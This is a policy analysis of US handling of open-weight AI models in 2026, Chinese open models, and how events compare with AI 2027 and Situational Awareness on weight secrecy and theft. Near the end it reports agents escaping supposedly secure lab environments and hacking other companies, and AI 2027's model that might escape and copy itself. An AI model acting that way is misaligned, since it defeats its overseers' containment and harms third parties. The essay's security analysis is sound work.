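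Being outside the framework does not give Chinese models any approval or protection. The statement about not restricting released open models limits how officials may interpret the framework and does not change other laws. The government can also still test Chinese models after release, since it can download them like anyone else. CAISI had already published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary one of Kimi K3 with its British counterpart. The Wilson Center found no public record of agencies using these results in purchasing or other decisions.

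Some observers thought the policy helped China anyway. Kyle Chan of Brookings pointed out that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser under Biden, expected the exemption to boost Chinese open-model companies. The exemption itself probably has little effect, because Washington could not have made Moonshot submit Kimi K3 and could only choose whether to delay American open models. The delay imposed on American closed models more plausibly helps China. Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*, reported that Senate Democrats blamed unclear federal rules for American companies' decisions to outsource.

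### Signals of support

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a security conference in Las Vegas in August that the administration was interested in supporting American open-source AI, which he thought had a "tremendous role". Later that month, the administration had an obvious opportunity to state this interest in writing but did not do so.

The appendix to the National Security Science and Technology Strategy lists 12 subfields of AI and autonomy. Open-weight AI is not among them, and the strategy's 24 pages never mention open weights or open-source software development, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list*. The wider list does include cryptocurrency technology and brain-computer interfaces. The omission is at most mild evidence of low priority, because openness is a way of releasing a model, which does not fit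 neatly into a list of technologies, and OSTP wrote that its lists were not comprehensive. But thirteen months earlier the White House had claimed that open models had geostrategic value, and one would expect a national security strategy to repeat that claim.

The White House's next agreement with the industry made no special provision for open models. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord with Trump, promising internal controls on dangerous abilities, a team to check them, outside audits and oversight by their boards (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). The signers were SpaceX, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia. Meta and Nvidia publish the weights of large models. On 3 December the signers agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers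 of AI accord on Thursday*.

The companies promised to monitor their models in both training and deployment. Nvidia can monitor models on its own servers, but not copies of Nemotron that other people have downloaded. The accord can therefore work for open models only before release.

Congress was slightly more direct, advancing the Open-Source AI Leadership Act in early September. The bill aims to promote the adoption of American open models and to publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). The first aim is close to the job the Action Plan had given NTIA, which apparently never held its meetings, and a law would at least make that job harder to neglect.

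The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January, so its supporters have to pass it in December or start again. Late additions usually go into the annual defence bill, but the fight over AI in that bill was about chip exports to China. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They have no obvious reason to oppose promoting American open models, but they have just promised so many investigations, including into chip sales, AI safety incidents and government surveillance, that a mild bill like this could easily wait.

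Democrats may also find it harder to separate support for open weights from Nvidia. Jensen Huang, who had led the July letter in support of open weights, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the White House announced the exemption. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that lobbying helped. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November in a scandal over his relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed its directors.

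Reuters reported that Trump and Vance backed Huang's return as a protector of American open models. If so, it was the White House's most forceful action for open models in 2026, but Trump had other reasons to want him back. Huang was close to the president, and Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after he resigned. Lau and colleagues report that Senate Democrats now intend to ask why Trump intervened. Open models gained powerful support in the White House, but Huang, their best-known American advocate, is likely to spend much of 2027 answering questions about China.

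### Measures aimed at Chinese open models

The administration has considered several ways to discourage the use of Chinese open models but had adopted none by late 2026, according to a Reuters story carried by Hindustan Times. In 2025 the administration discussed an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The NSA and Cairncross's office considered a public warning. Commerce considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to export to.

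The Entity List is poorly suited to restricting downloaded weights. It controls what Americans send to a listed company, while the weights come from the company and are already copied onto American machines. Listing Alibaba could cut it off from American technology and would worry lawyers at companies that use Qwen, but it would not remove those copies. A liability rule would work better because it would apply to the American host, which is subject to American courts. It would also make Chinese models more expensive without banning them.

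Most recently, the Treasury Department and OSTP have discussed requiring American companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese AI models. Reuters' sources, who gave Airbnb as an example of such companies, described this as a way to discourage the practice without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. Moolenaar, the chairman of the House China committee, welcomed it but thought risks remain even when a company runs the model on its own machines.

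A disclosure rule would help show how much American companies rely on Chinese models, which nobody knows now. However, the rule would have to define what counts as Chinese. Cursor's Composer 2 is an American product built on a Chinese model, and the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, writes that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are too. Companies could avoid a rule that covered only unmodified models by lightly fine-tuning them, but a rule that covered everything derived from a Chinese model would require thousands of small developers to trace the origins of their software. Disclosure also may not deter customers who care mainly about price.

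Any such shaming would also apply to the federal government. Reuters had reported in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused the model's developer of copying Anthropic's technology.

Moolenaar and his fellow chairman, Andrew Garbarino, went further in their November report, recommending that the government keep Chinese open models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and build up American open models to replace them. They expected removal to take years if the country waited (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026). Their concern about waiting is fair for a water company that has built a model into its control software, but less convincing for a company like DoorDash, which can send the same request to a different model.

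Limits on federal contract work are the most practical of these ideas, because the government can decide what it buys without regulating anyone else. They would still need a definition of a Chinese model and a rule for contractors whose programmers use tools such as Cursor on government projects. The recommendation to help American developers addresses the gap in the Action Plan, which offered no money to train open models. But the chairmen are Republicans and will lose their committees in January. The administration could adopt the purchasing limits itself, while new funding would need approval from the Democratic Congress.

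### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a way for the government to get more American open models without paying for them. American companies have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them share information and act jointly against threats such as theft and distillation without the risk of being sued for collusion. The paper would limit this protection to companies that promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, with independent evaluators checking each model for risks before release.

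The release schedule is the most original part. The institute attributes the popularity of Chinese models partly to irregular American releases, which are hard for developers to plan around. OpenAI's long gap since gpt-oss is an example. Regular releases would also lead hosts to compete to offer American models, as they do with Chinese models, which keeps those cheap.

For the trade to work, a published model has to beat the Chinese alternatives, be safe enough to release, and not threaten the company's intellectual property. The institute concedes that few models may meet all three requirements. To match Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December, Anthropic would have had to give away a model as good as Claude Fable 5.1, its flagship from three months earlier. A company that charges for its models would have to value antitrust protection very highly to agree to that. It could more easily publish a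 small model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-20b. Which kind of model the public got would depend on how "capable" was defined.

The two halves of the bargain also conflict. Companies want to cooperate to stop Chinese laboratories from distilling their models, but in return they would publish weights that the same laboratories could download. This makes some sense if the published model is well behind the protected one, because a rival gains less from it. But the further behind it is, the less likely it is to displace Kimi or Qwen.

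Independent evaluation is meant to determine whether a model is safe, but evaluators would have to judge how the model behaves after an attacker has altered it, and researchers have no safeguard that reliably survives such changes. If a company keeps its antitrust protection without publishing a model that fails the evaluation, it has an incentive to build models that fail. If it loses the protection, it has an incentive to find a lenient evaluator.

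A company could also keep to the schedule but publish under a licence that stops other hosts from selling the model cheaply, which would remove the price competition the institute is counting on. The institute reports that 81% of Chinese open models with more than 20 billion weights use the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, compared with 29% of American ones.

Finally, Congress would have to loosen antitrust law for some of the richest companies in the country, and the incoming majority has promised to investigate several of them. Companies that already publish strong open models, such as Nvidia, might accept the bargain because they would have to change little. Anthropic sells only closed models and complains most about distillation, so it has the most to gain from the protection, but it would also have to change the most to qualify.

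## Scenarios that assume secret weights, compared with events

Two widely read forecasts, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) and *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, describe a future in which the weights of the best AI models become secrets on the level of nuclear weapons designs. Federal support for publishing weights conflicts with these forecasts less than it seems to, because they are about the strongest models, whose weights American companies still mostly keep private. The open models Washington has encouraged or left alone trail those models by months. Events have cast more doubt on another assumption, that whoever keeps its weights secret will stay far ahead.

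### What the forecasters expected

Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, thought that by about 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he wrote that American companies had to protect their models' weights and what he called algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that improve training. He thought companies guarded both about as well as an ordinary startup guards its software.

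His worst case was the theft of a model that could automate AI research. China could run the stolen copy to speed up its own research and wipe out the American lead. He did not think companies could stop a determined state by themselves. He thought only a government could provide the necessary measures, including data centres cut off from the internet, intensive vetting of staff, and rooms built for classified material where researchers would work.

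In *The Project*, a later chapter, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 there would be some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. The leading companies would "voluntarily" merge, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected the arrangement to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing more than outright nationalisation.

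Aschenbrenner also predicted that the gap between open models and the best closed ones would widen. He argued that open models were good in 2024 because companies had published their methods until recently, but the leading companies had now stopped.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a month-by-month story. It follows OpenBrain, an invented company that stands for whichever American developer is ahead, and a Chinese rival called DeepCent, which is about six months behind in mid-2026. The main events that concern weights are:

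- In early 2026 several public models, one of them open-weight, match or beat Agent-0, OpenBrain's older model.
- In January 2027 OpenBrain keeps its new Agent-2 in-house. The model triples the speed of its algorithmic research, and tests suggest it could escape and copy itself.
- In February 2027 China steals Agent-2's weights, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team.
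- In May 2027 OpenBrain's contract with the Defense Department requires security clearances for everyone working on its models.
- In July 2027 OpenBrain sells a cheaper, weaker model, Agent-3-mini, and keeps the full Agent-3 to itself.
- In October 2027, after a leak to the press, government officials join company managers on a committee that oversees OpenBrain.

The story then splits into two endings. It mentions open-weight models briefly in its account of early 2026 and gives them no important role after that. Nobody in the story's Washington bans or promotes them, so real federal policy on open models can't easily contradict the story directly.

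### RAND's security levels

Forecasters took their scale for how well a company guards its weights from a 2024 report by RAND, an American policy research institute. Each of its five levels is defined by the attackers a company can hold off. The table follows Romeo Dean's summary in *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*.

| Level | Attackers the company can hold off | Attackers' budget | Attackers' time and people |
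| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Hobbyists and untargeted attacks | Up to $1,000 | Several days |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | Several months, about 10 people |
| 4 | Intelligence agencies on ordinary operations | Up to $10 million | A year, about 100 people |
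| 5 | The most capable states on a top priority | Up to $1 billion | Several years, about 1,000 people |

Under Dean's more exact definition of the levels, a company reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt to steal them within two months. He placed startups such as OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2, because about a thousand employees could handle the weights in their daily work, and thought Google might be at level 3. He expected the leaders to reach level 3 in 2026 and level 4 only after the theft. Even a top-priority government effort would take about a year to get from level 3 to level 5.

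Unpublished methods are harder to guard than weights. Dean estimated that a thief would have to take two terabytes to steal the weights, but only about a kilobyte of text a month to learn the most important recent methods. That is two billion times less (he wrote a million, which seems to be a slip), and little enough for an employee to memorise.

Dean also discussed open models in more detail than the main story does. He expected Chinese companies to keep releasing them while they were behind, because they had little to hide and gained from sharing with one another, and to stop once China had caught up by stealing American weights. His account implied that in 2026 Chinese open models would be strong and American laboratories imperfectly guarded, and both were true that year.

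### Grades and revisions

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by two of the scenario's authors, estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace the scenario described. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, Agent-2 is stolen in February 2027, 22 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the theft would happen in about February 2028.

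The AI Futures Project's scenario put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but the project also found that by early 2026 the top American companies seemed to be within two months of one another. A company with a nine-month lead can keep its best model in-house for half a year and still be first to market, but it would probably lose customers if it tried this with a two-month lead.

According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that thought the original dates in *AI 2027* were too early, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. In July 2026 their team published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, points out that *Plan A* is a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was a forecast. *Plan A* should therefore not count as a revision of the earlier dates.

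*Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, graded eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions in mid-2026. Three were on track, two were open, two were too early to grade, and one was wrong. The wrong prediction was that open models would fade and leave American companies with a lasting advantage. The post put DeepSeek and Qwen three to six months behind the best closed models.

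The word "fade" comes from the scorecard, and Aschenbrenner's chapter is worded a little more carefully. Still, Epoch AI's average lags, three months from 2023 to late 2025 and four months in early 2026, show little of the divergence he expected among public models. The scorecard's verdict would change to "open" if the lag stayed above about 18 months for two generations of models, and no lag measured in 2026 was close to that.

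The government project is harder to judge because its deadline has not passed. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that by 21 May 2026 the companies had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and the administration had not used the Defense Production Act to create such a project. Export controls on chips had loosened, the opposite of what Aschenbrenner wanted.

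Events seem to give more support to his low opinion of laboratory security. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #190* that OpenAI had caught an employee planting a physical listening device in October 2026. Two weeks later, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #192* that friendly hackers had got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging system, through another company's software. Neither incident involved weights, but a thief could learn unpublished methods through openings like these. Level 5 was still a future goal when a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force gave *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The task force, about 40 people from across the industry, wants to make level 5 possible for American companies within three years.

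### Where federal policy conflicts with the forecasts

In *AI 2027*, the White House responds to stronger AI by guarding it. The real White House called for leading American open models, let developers decide whether to publish, and exempted open models from its August 2026 testing framework. It imposed no general secrecy and dropped Biden's export control on closed weights.

Two weeks after the Action Plan came out, Arnold (2025) argued in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that the plan's light touch left American laboratories open to theft and sabotage by Chinese intelligence.

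The best evidence that events conflict with these scenarios comes from the spring of 2026. Aschenbrenner had written that a frightening demonstration, perhaps of AI hacking critical systems on its own, would help push Washington towards a state project. The hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos came close to such a demonstration. Officials responded with voluntary tests that left out open-weight models. A government moving towards a Manhattan Project for AI would probably have worried about those models too.

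The conflict is greatest over training methods. A developer can release a model's weights while keeping most of its methods secret, but the Action Plan also praises fully open-source models, and Nvidia and Reflection AI have published parts of their methods. By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, a good method can be more valuable than a set of weights because it improves every model trained afterwards. He would have more reason to object to a frontier laboratory publishing its training code than to it releasing the weights of last year's model.

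### Where it does not

Both forecasts allow for companies publishing or selling weaker models. In AI 2027, OpenBrain sells cheaper versions of its models while keeping the best for itself. OpenAI similarly published the weights of gpt-oss but not of GPT-5. Even Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind the best closed models on sale. The Action Plan also asked agencies to help leading developers protect their work from spies, as Aschenbrenner wanted, but gave the agencies no way to compel companies.

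The strongest models also became harder to access during 2026. Anthropic first gave Mythos only to selected organisations. The June export controls and OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 followed. In late October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which topped a leading index while the public still could not use it, as Mowshowitz complained.

Aschenbrenner also predicted the method correctly. He expected companies to yield to the federal government "voluntarily", and the August framework is voluntary in that sense.

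### The tiered reading

Özcan and colleagues published their study a week after the Action Plan but wrote as though officials were still drafting it, so their reading was a prediction. They thought the United States might adopt a "tier-based" policy, encouraging open weights up to some level of capability while protecting the most advanced models as national security assets. They noted that several developers already behaved this way.

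The description fits 2026 quite well, with the large exception that Washington has no capability threshold. Its testing exemption depends on whether a model is open, not on how capable it is. The apparent tiers come mostly from companies' commercial choices. Companies keep their best models closed because they can charge for them, and the government has not yet had to decide what to do about a company that releases its best model openly. If officials carry out their idea of adding open models to the framework when capabilities jump, the policy will have a real upper tier.

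Özcan and colleagues wanted different tiers, based on how safe a model had proved to be, and the federal framework has no equivalent. Under their proposal, credentialed researchers could download a risky but scientifically useful model through a verified-access programme, much as biomedical databases control access to patient records. Özcan and colleagues accepted that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

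In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) took the idea of tiers further, arguing that AI was splitting permanently into a commercial track, dominated by open models, and a classified state track that the public cannot see. He added that a security-minded government has reason to like open weights because no supplier can withdraw them. That February, the administration had formally designated one supplier, Anthropic, a supply chain risk during a dispute with the company.

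Grogan's paper is polemical, and outsiders have no way to check claims about a secret track. The paper also rests on the claim that open models had already reached the frontier, which later tests contradict. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports the joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3. On 41 recent weaknesses in Google's V8 software, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged 20. It finished a simulated corporate attack once in ten attempts, against six or seven for the strongest closed models. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of them. Even so, the closed models were clearly in a higher tier at hacking.

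Beijing may also be moving towards tiers. In July 2026, China's Commerce Ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access, and the options went as far as barring public release, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026). Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes a possible system of graded rules. Dean Ball, who led the drafting of the Action Plan and by then worked at OpenAI, wrote that month that he was surprised Beijing still let a model as capable as Moonshot's Kimi K3 come out with open weights.

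### How long secrecy protects a lead

The published lag compares open models with closed ones that people can use. A company usually has a model for some time before it sells it, so the distance to the true frontier is longer:

gap to the true frontier = public lag + holding time

In early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about as good as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released three months earlier. If Anthropic had finished that model three months before releasing it, Kimi had reached the level Anthropic had privately in June.

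Companies rarely disclose the holding time, so three months is an assumption, though one case gives it some support. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) says Anthropic had Mythos's hacking ability by March 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The two models may not be equally strong, and Anthropic had unusual safety reasons for holding Mythos back.

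The table uses two lags from the comparison of American and Chinese models: three months for general ability and seven months for hacking. The last two columns show how much time a thief saves by stealing the weights instead of waiting for an equally good open model.

| Public lag (months) | Holding time | Gap to the true frontier | Saved by theft one month after the model is finished | Saved by theft on the day of release |
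| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 7 | 6 | 13 | 12 | 7 |

With a three-month holding time, secrecy protects a lead for about six months in general ability and ten in hacking. After that, a would-be thief could download an equally good model. In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 about a month after OpenBrain decides to withhold it. On these figures, the theft would save China five to nine months.

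Impressions can make the gap look much smaller than it is. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported excitement in Silicon Valley that GLM-5.2 could match models like Claude Opus 4.8 as an agent. On AISI's long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 only matched the much older Opus 4.5.

Holding a model back for longer does not always widen the gap. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 April, and an open model matches it on 1 July. The public lag, measured from release, is three months, and the gap, measured from completion, is six. Now suppose the company delays the release until 1 July. If the open developers work independently, they still catch up on 1 July, so the gap stays at six months and the public lag falls to zero. If they need to distil the released model or study how it behaves, they catch up on 1 October, and the gap grows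 to nine months. Three more months of secrecy therefore widen the gap by zero to three months. Similarly, the 30 days that a federal review can add to a closed model's release would widen it by zero to 30 days.

This is a reason to interpret a short public lag carefully, since it can mean either that open models are doing well or that the best closed models have not been released.

A thief's advantage also wears off. If the victim closes every leak after the theft and the thief, short of chips, does research at half the victim's pace, the thief falls another half month behind every month. Starting one month behind, it would be six months behind again after ten months. To keep up, it would have to steal another model or get more chips.

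A commenter on the scorecard objected that open models were so far behind that the logic of an arms race still held. The scorecard's author replied that if a near-frontier open model appears within months, locking down weights "buys time, not denial". That is a fair summary of the table, but it does not establish how much the time is worth.

### When a few months are worth years

Kokotajlo and colleagues think the time could matter a great deal. They express AI's effect on research speed as a multiplier, which is how many months of ordinary progress in algorithms a company makes in one month. In their scenario, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, so DeepCent's six-month lag amounts to about nine months of ordinary progress.

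By August 2027 DeepCent has cut its lag behind OpenBrain by two-thirds, to two months, but the gap in research progress has almost quadrupled. OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 in June to 25 in August. At an average of about 17.5, those two months contain 35 months of ordinary progress.

The short lags of 2026 are evidence against secrecy giving a long-lasting advantage at the present speed of progress, but they do not refute *AI 2027*, which depends on AI research speeding up many times over. If that happens, a company could gain a decisive lead in the few months during which its weights are still secret. Without that speedup, six months is a useful commercial lead but a modest military one.

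### Chips and methods

Open weights do not give everyone OpenBrain's power, because running a model takes chips. In June 2027 OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of Agent-3 on 6% of its computing power, so all of its computing power would run about 4.2 million. Someone with a thousandth as much could run about 4,000 copies if they did nothing else. That is far too few to keep up with OpenBrain's research, which also needs a quarter of its chips for experiments, but 4,000 tireless expert programmers would be plenty for a criminal group. Publishing a very strong model therefore affects the danger of misuse more than the race between countries.

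A shortage of chips is also why the theft doesn't put China ahead in *AI 2027*. In August 2027 DeepCent has 10% of the world's computing power, OpenBrain 20%, and all American companies together 70%. DeepCent runs the stolen model but progresses half as fast as OpenBrain. A forecaster who accepts this would expect American rules on chip exports to affect the outcome more than the rules on open weights.

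Aschenbrenner estimated, however, that unpublished American methods could be worth as much as a ten- to hundredfold increase in computing power, enough to make up for a large shortage of chips. Events have weakened this claim. The scorecard credits DeepSeek with genuine, published advances in model design, so useful methods have been flowing out of China as well as into it. Distillation also lets a competitor copy some of what a method achieves without learning the method. Companies can limit access to their models to guard against distillation, which may turn out to be a better commercial reason for secrecy than guarding against theft.

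### Which predictions still stand

The theft is still plausible. Nobody appears to have announced the theft of a leading model's weights by December 2026, but the scenario places it two months later. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that unreleased models are the ones to worry about, especially those designed to automate research or produce training data. That fits the table, where early theft saves the most time. China would gain little by stealing a model it could match with an open one within weeks.

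The danger of an AI system getting out of its laboratory arose earlier than in the scenario, where the safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2 might be able to hack its way out. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from internal environments that were supposed to be secure and hacked into other companies. None of these agents is known to have copied its own weights elsewhere, but measures against theft would not have been enough to contain them.

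The scenario's predictions about China have been less accurate. In AI 2027, the Chinese government begins nationalising AI research in mid-2026 and gathers the best researchers around DeepCent. In late 2026, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba were still separate companies, and most were still publishing strong models. The talks at the Commerce Ministry are a small step in the predicted direction.

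America's allies have better options than *AI 2027* gives them. In that scenario, they learn late that Washington has placated them with obsolete models, and they can do little except protest. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing after Anthropic's models became unavailable in allied countries without warning, advise smaller states to negotiate guaranteed access, run models on their own hardware and keep open-weight models as a hedge. They warn that this hedge is politically vulnerable because it depends largely on Chinese companies. American companies could supply some of these open-weight models without publishing their best ones.

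The scenario's biggest omission is the risk of misuse from open models. When OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini in July 2027, an outside tester fine-tunes it on biological weapons data, and the government concludes that terrorists with the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. In the scenario, the public is safe because the model runs only on OpenBrain's servers and resists attempts to trick it. But if open models trailed publicly released closed models by three to seven months, as they did in 2026, an equally capable open model would appear between October 2027 and February 2028, and anyone could then repeat the tester's experiment. A real government would have to persuade developers everywhere, including in China, to withhold their weights, or use those months to prepare defences.
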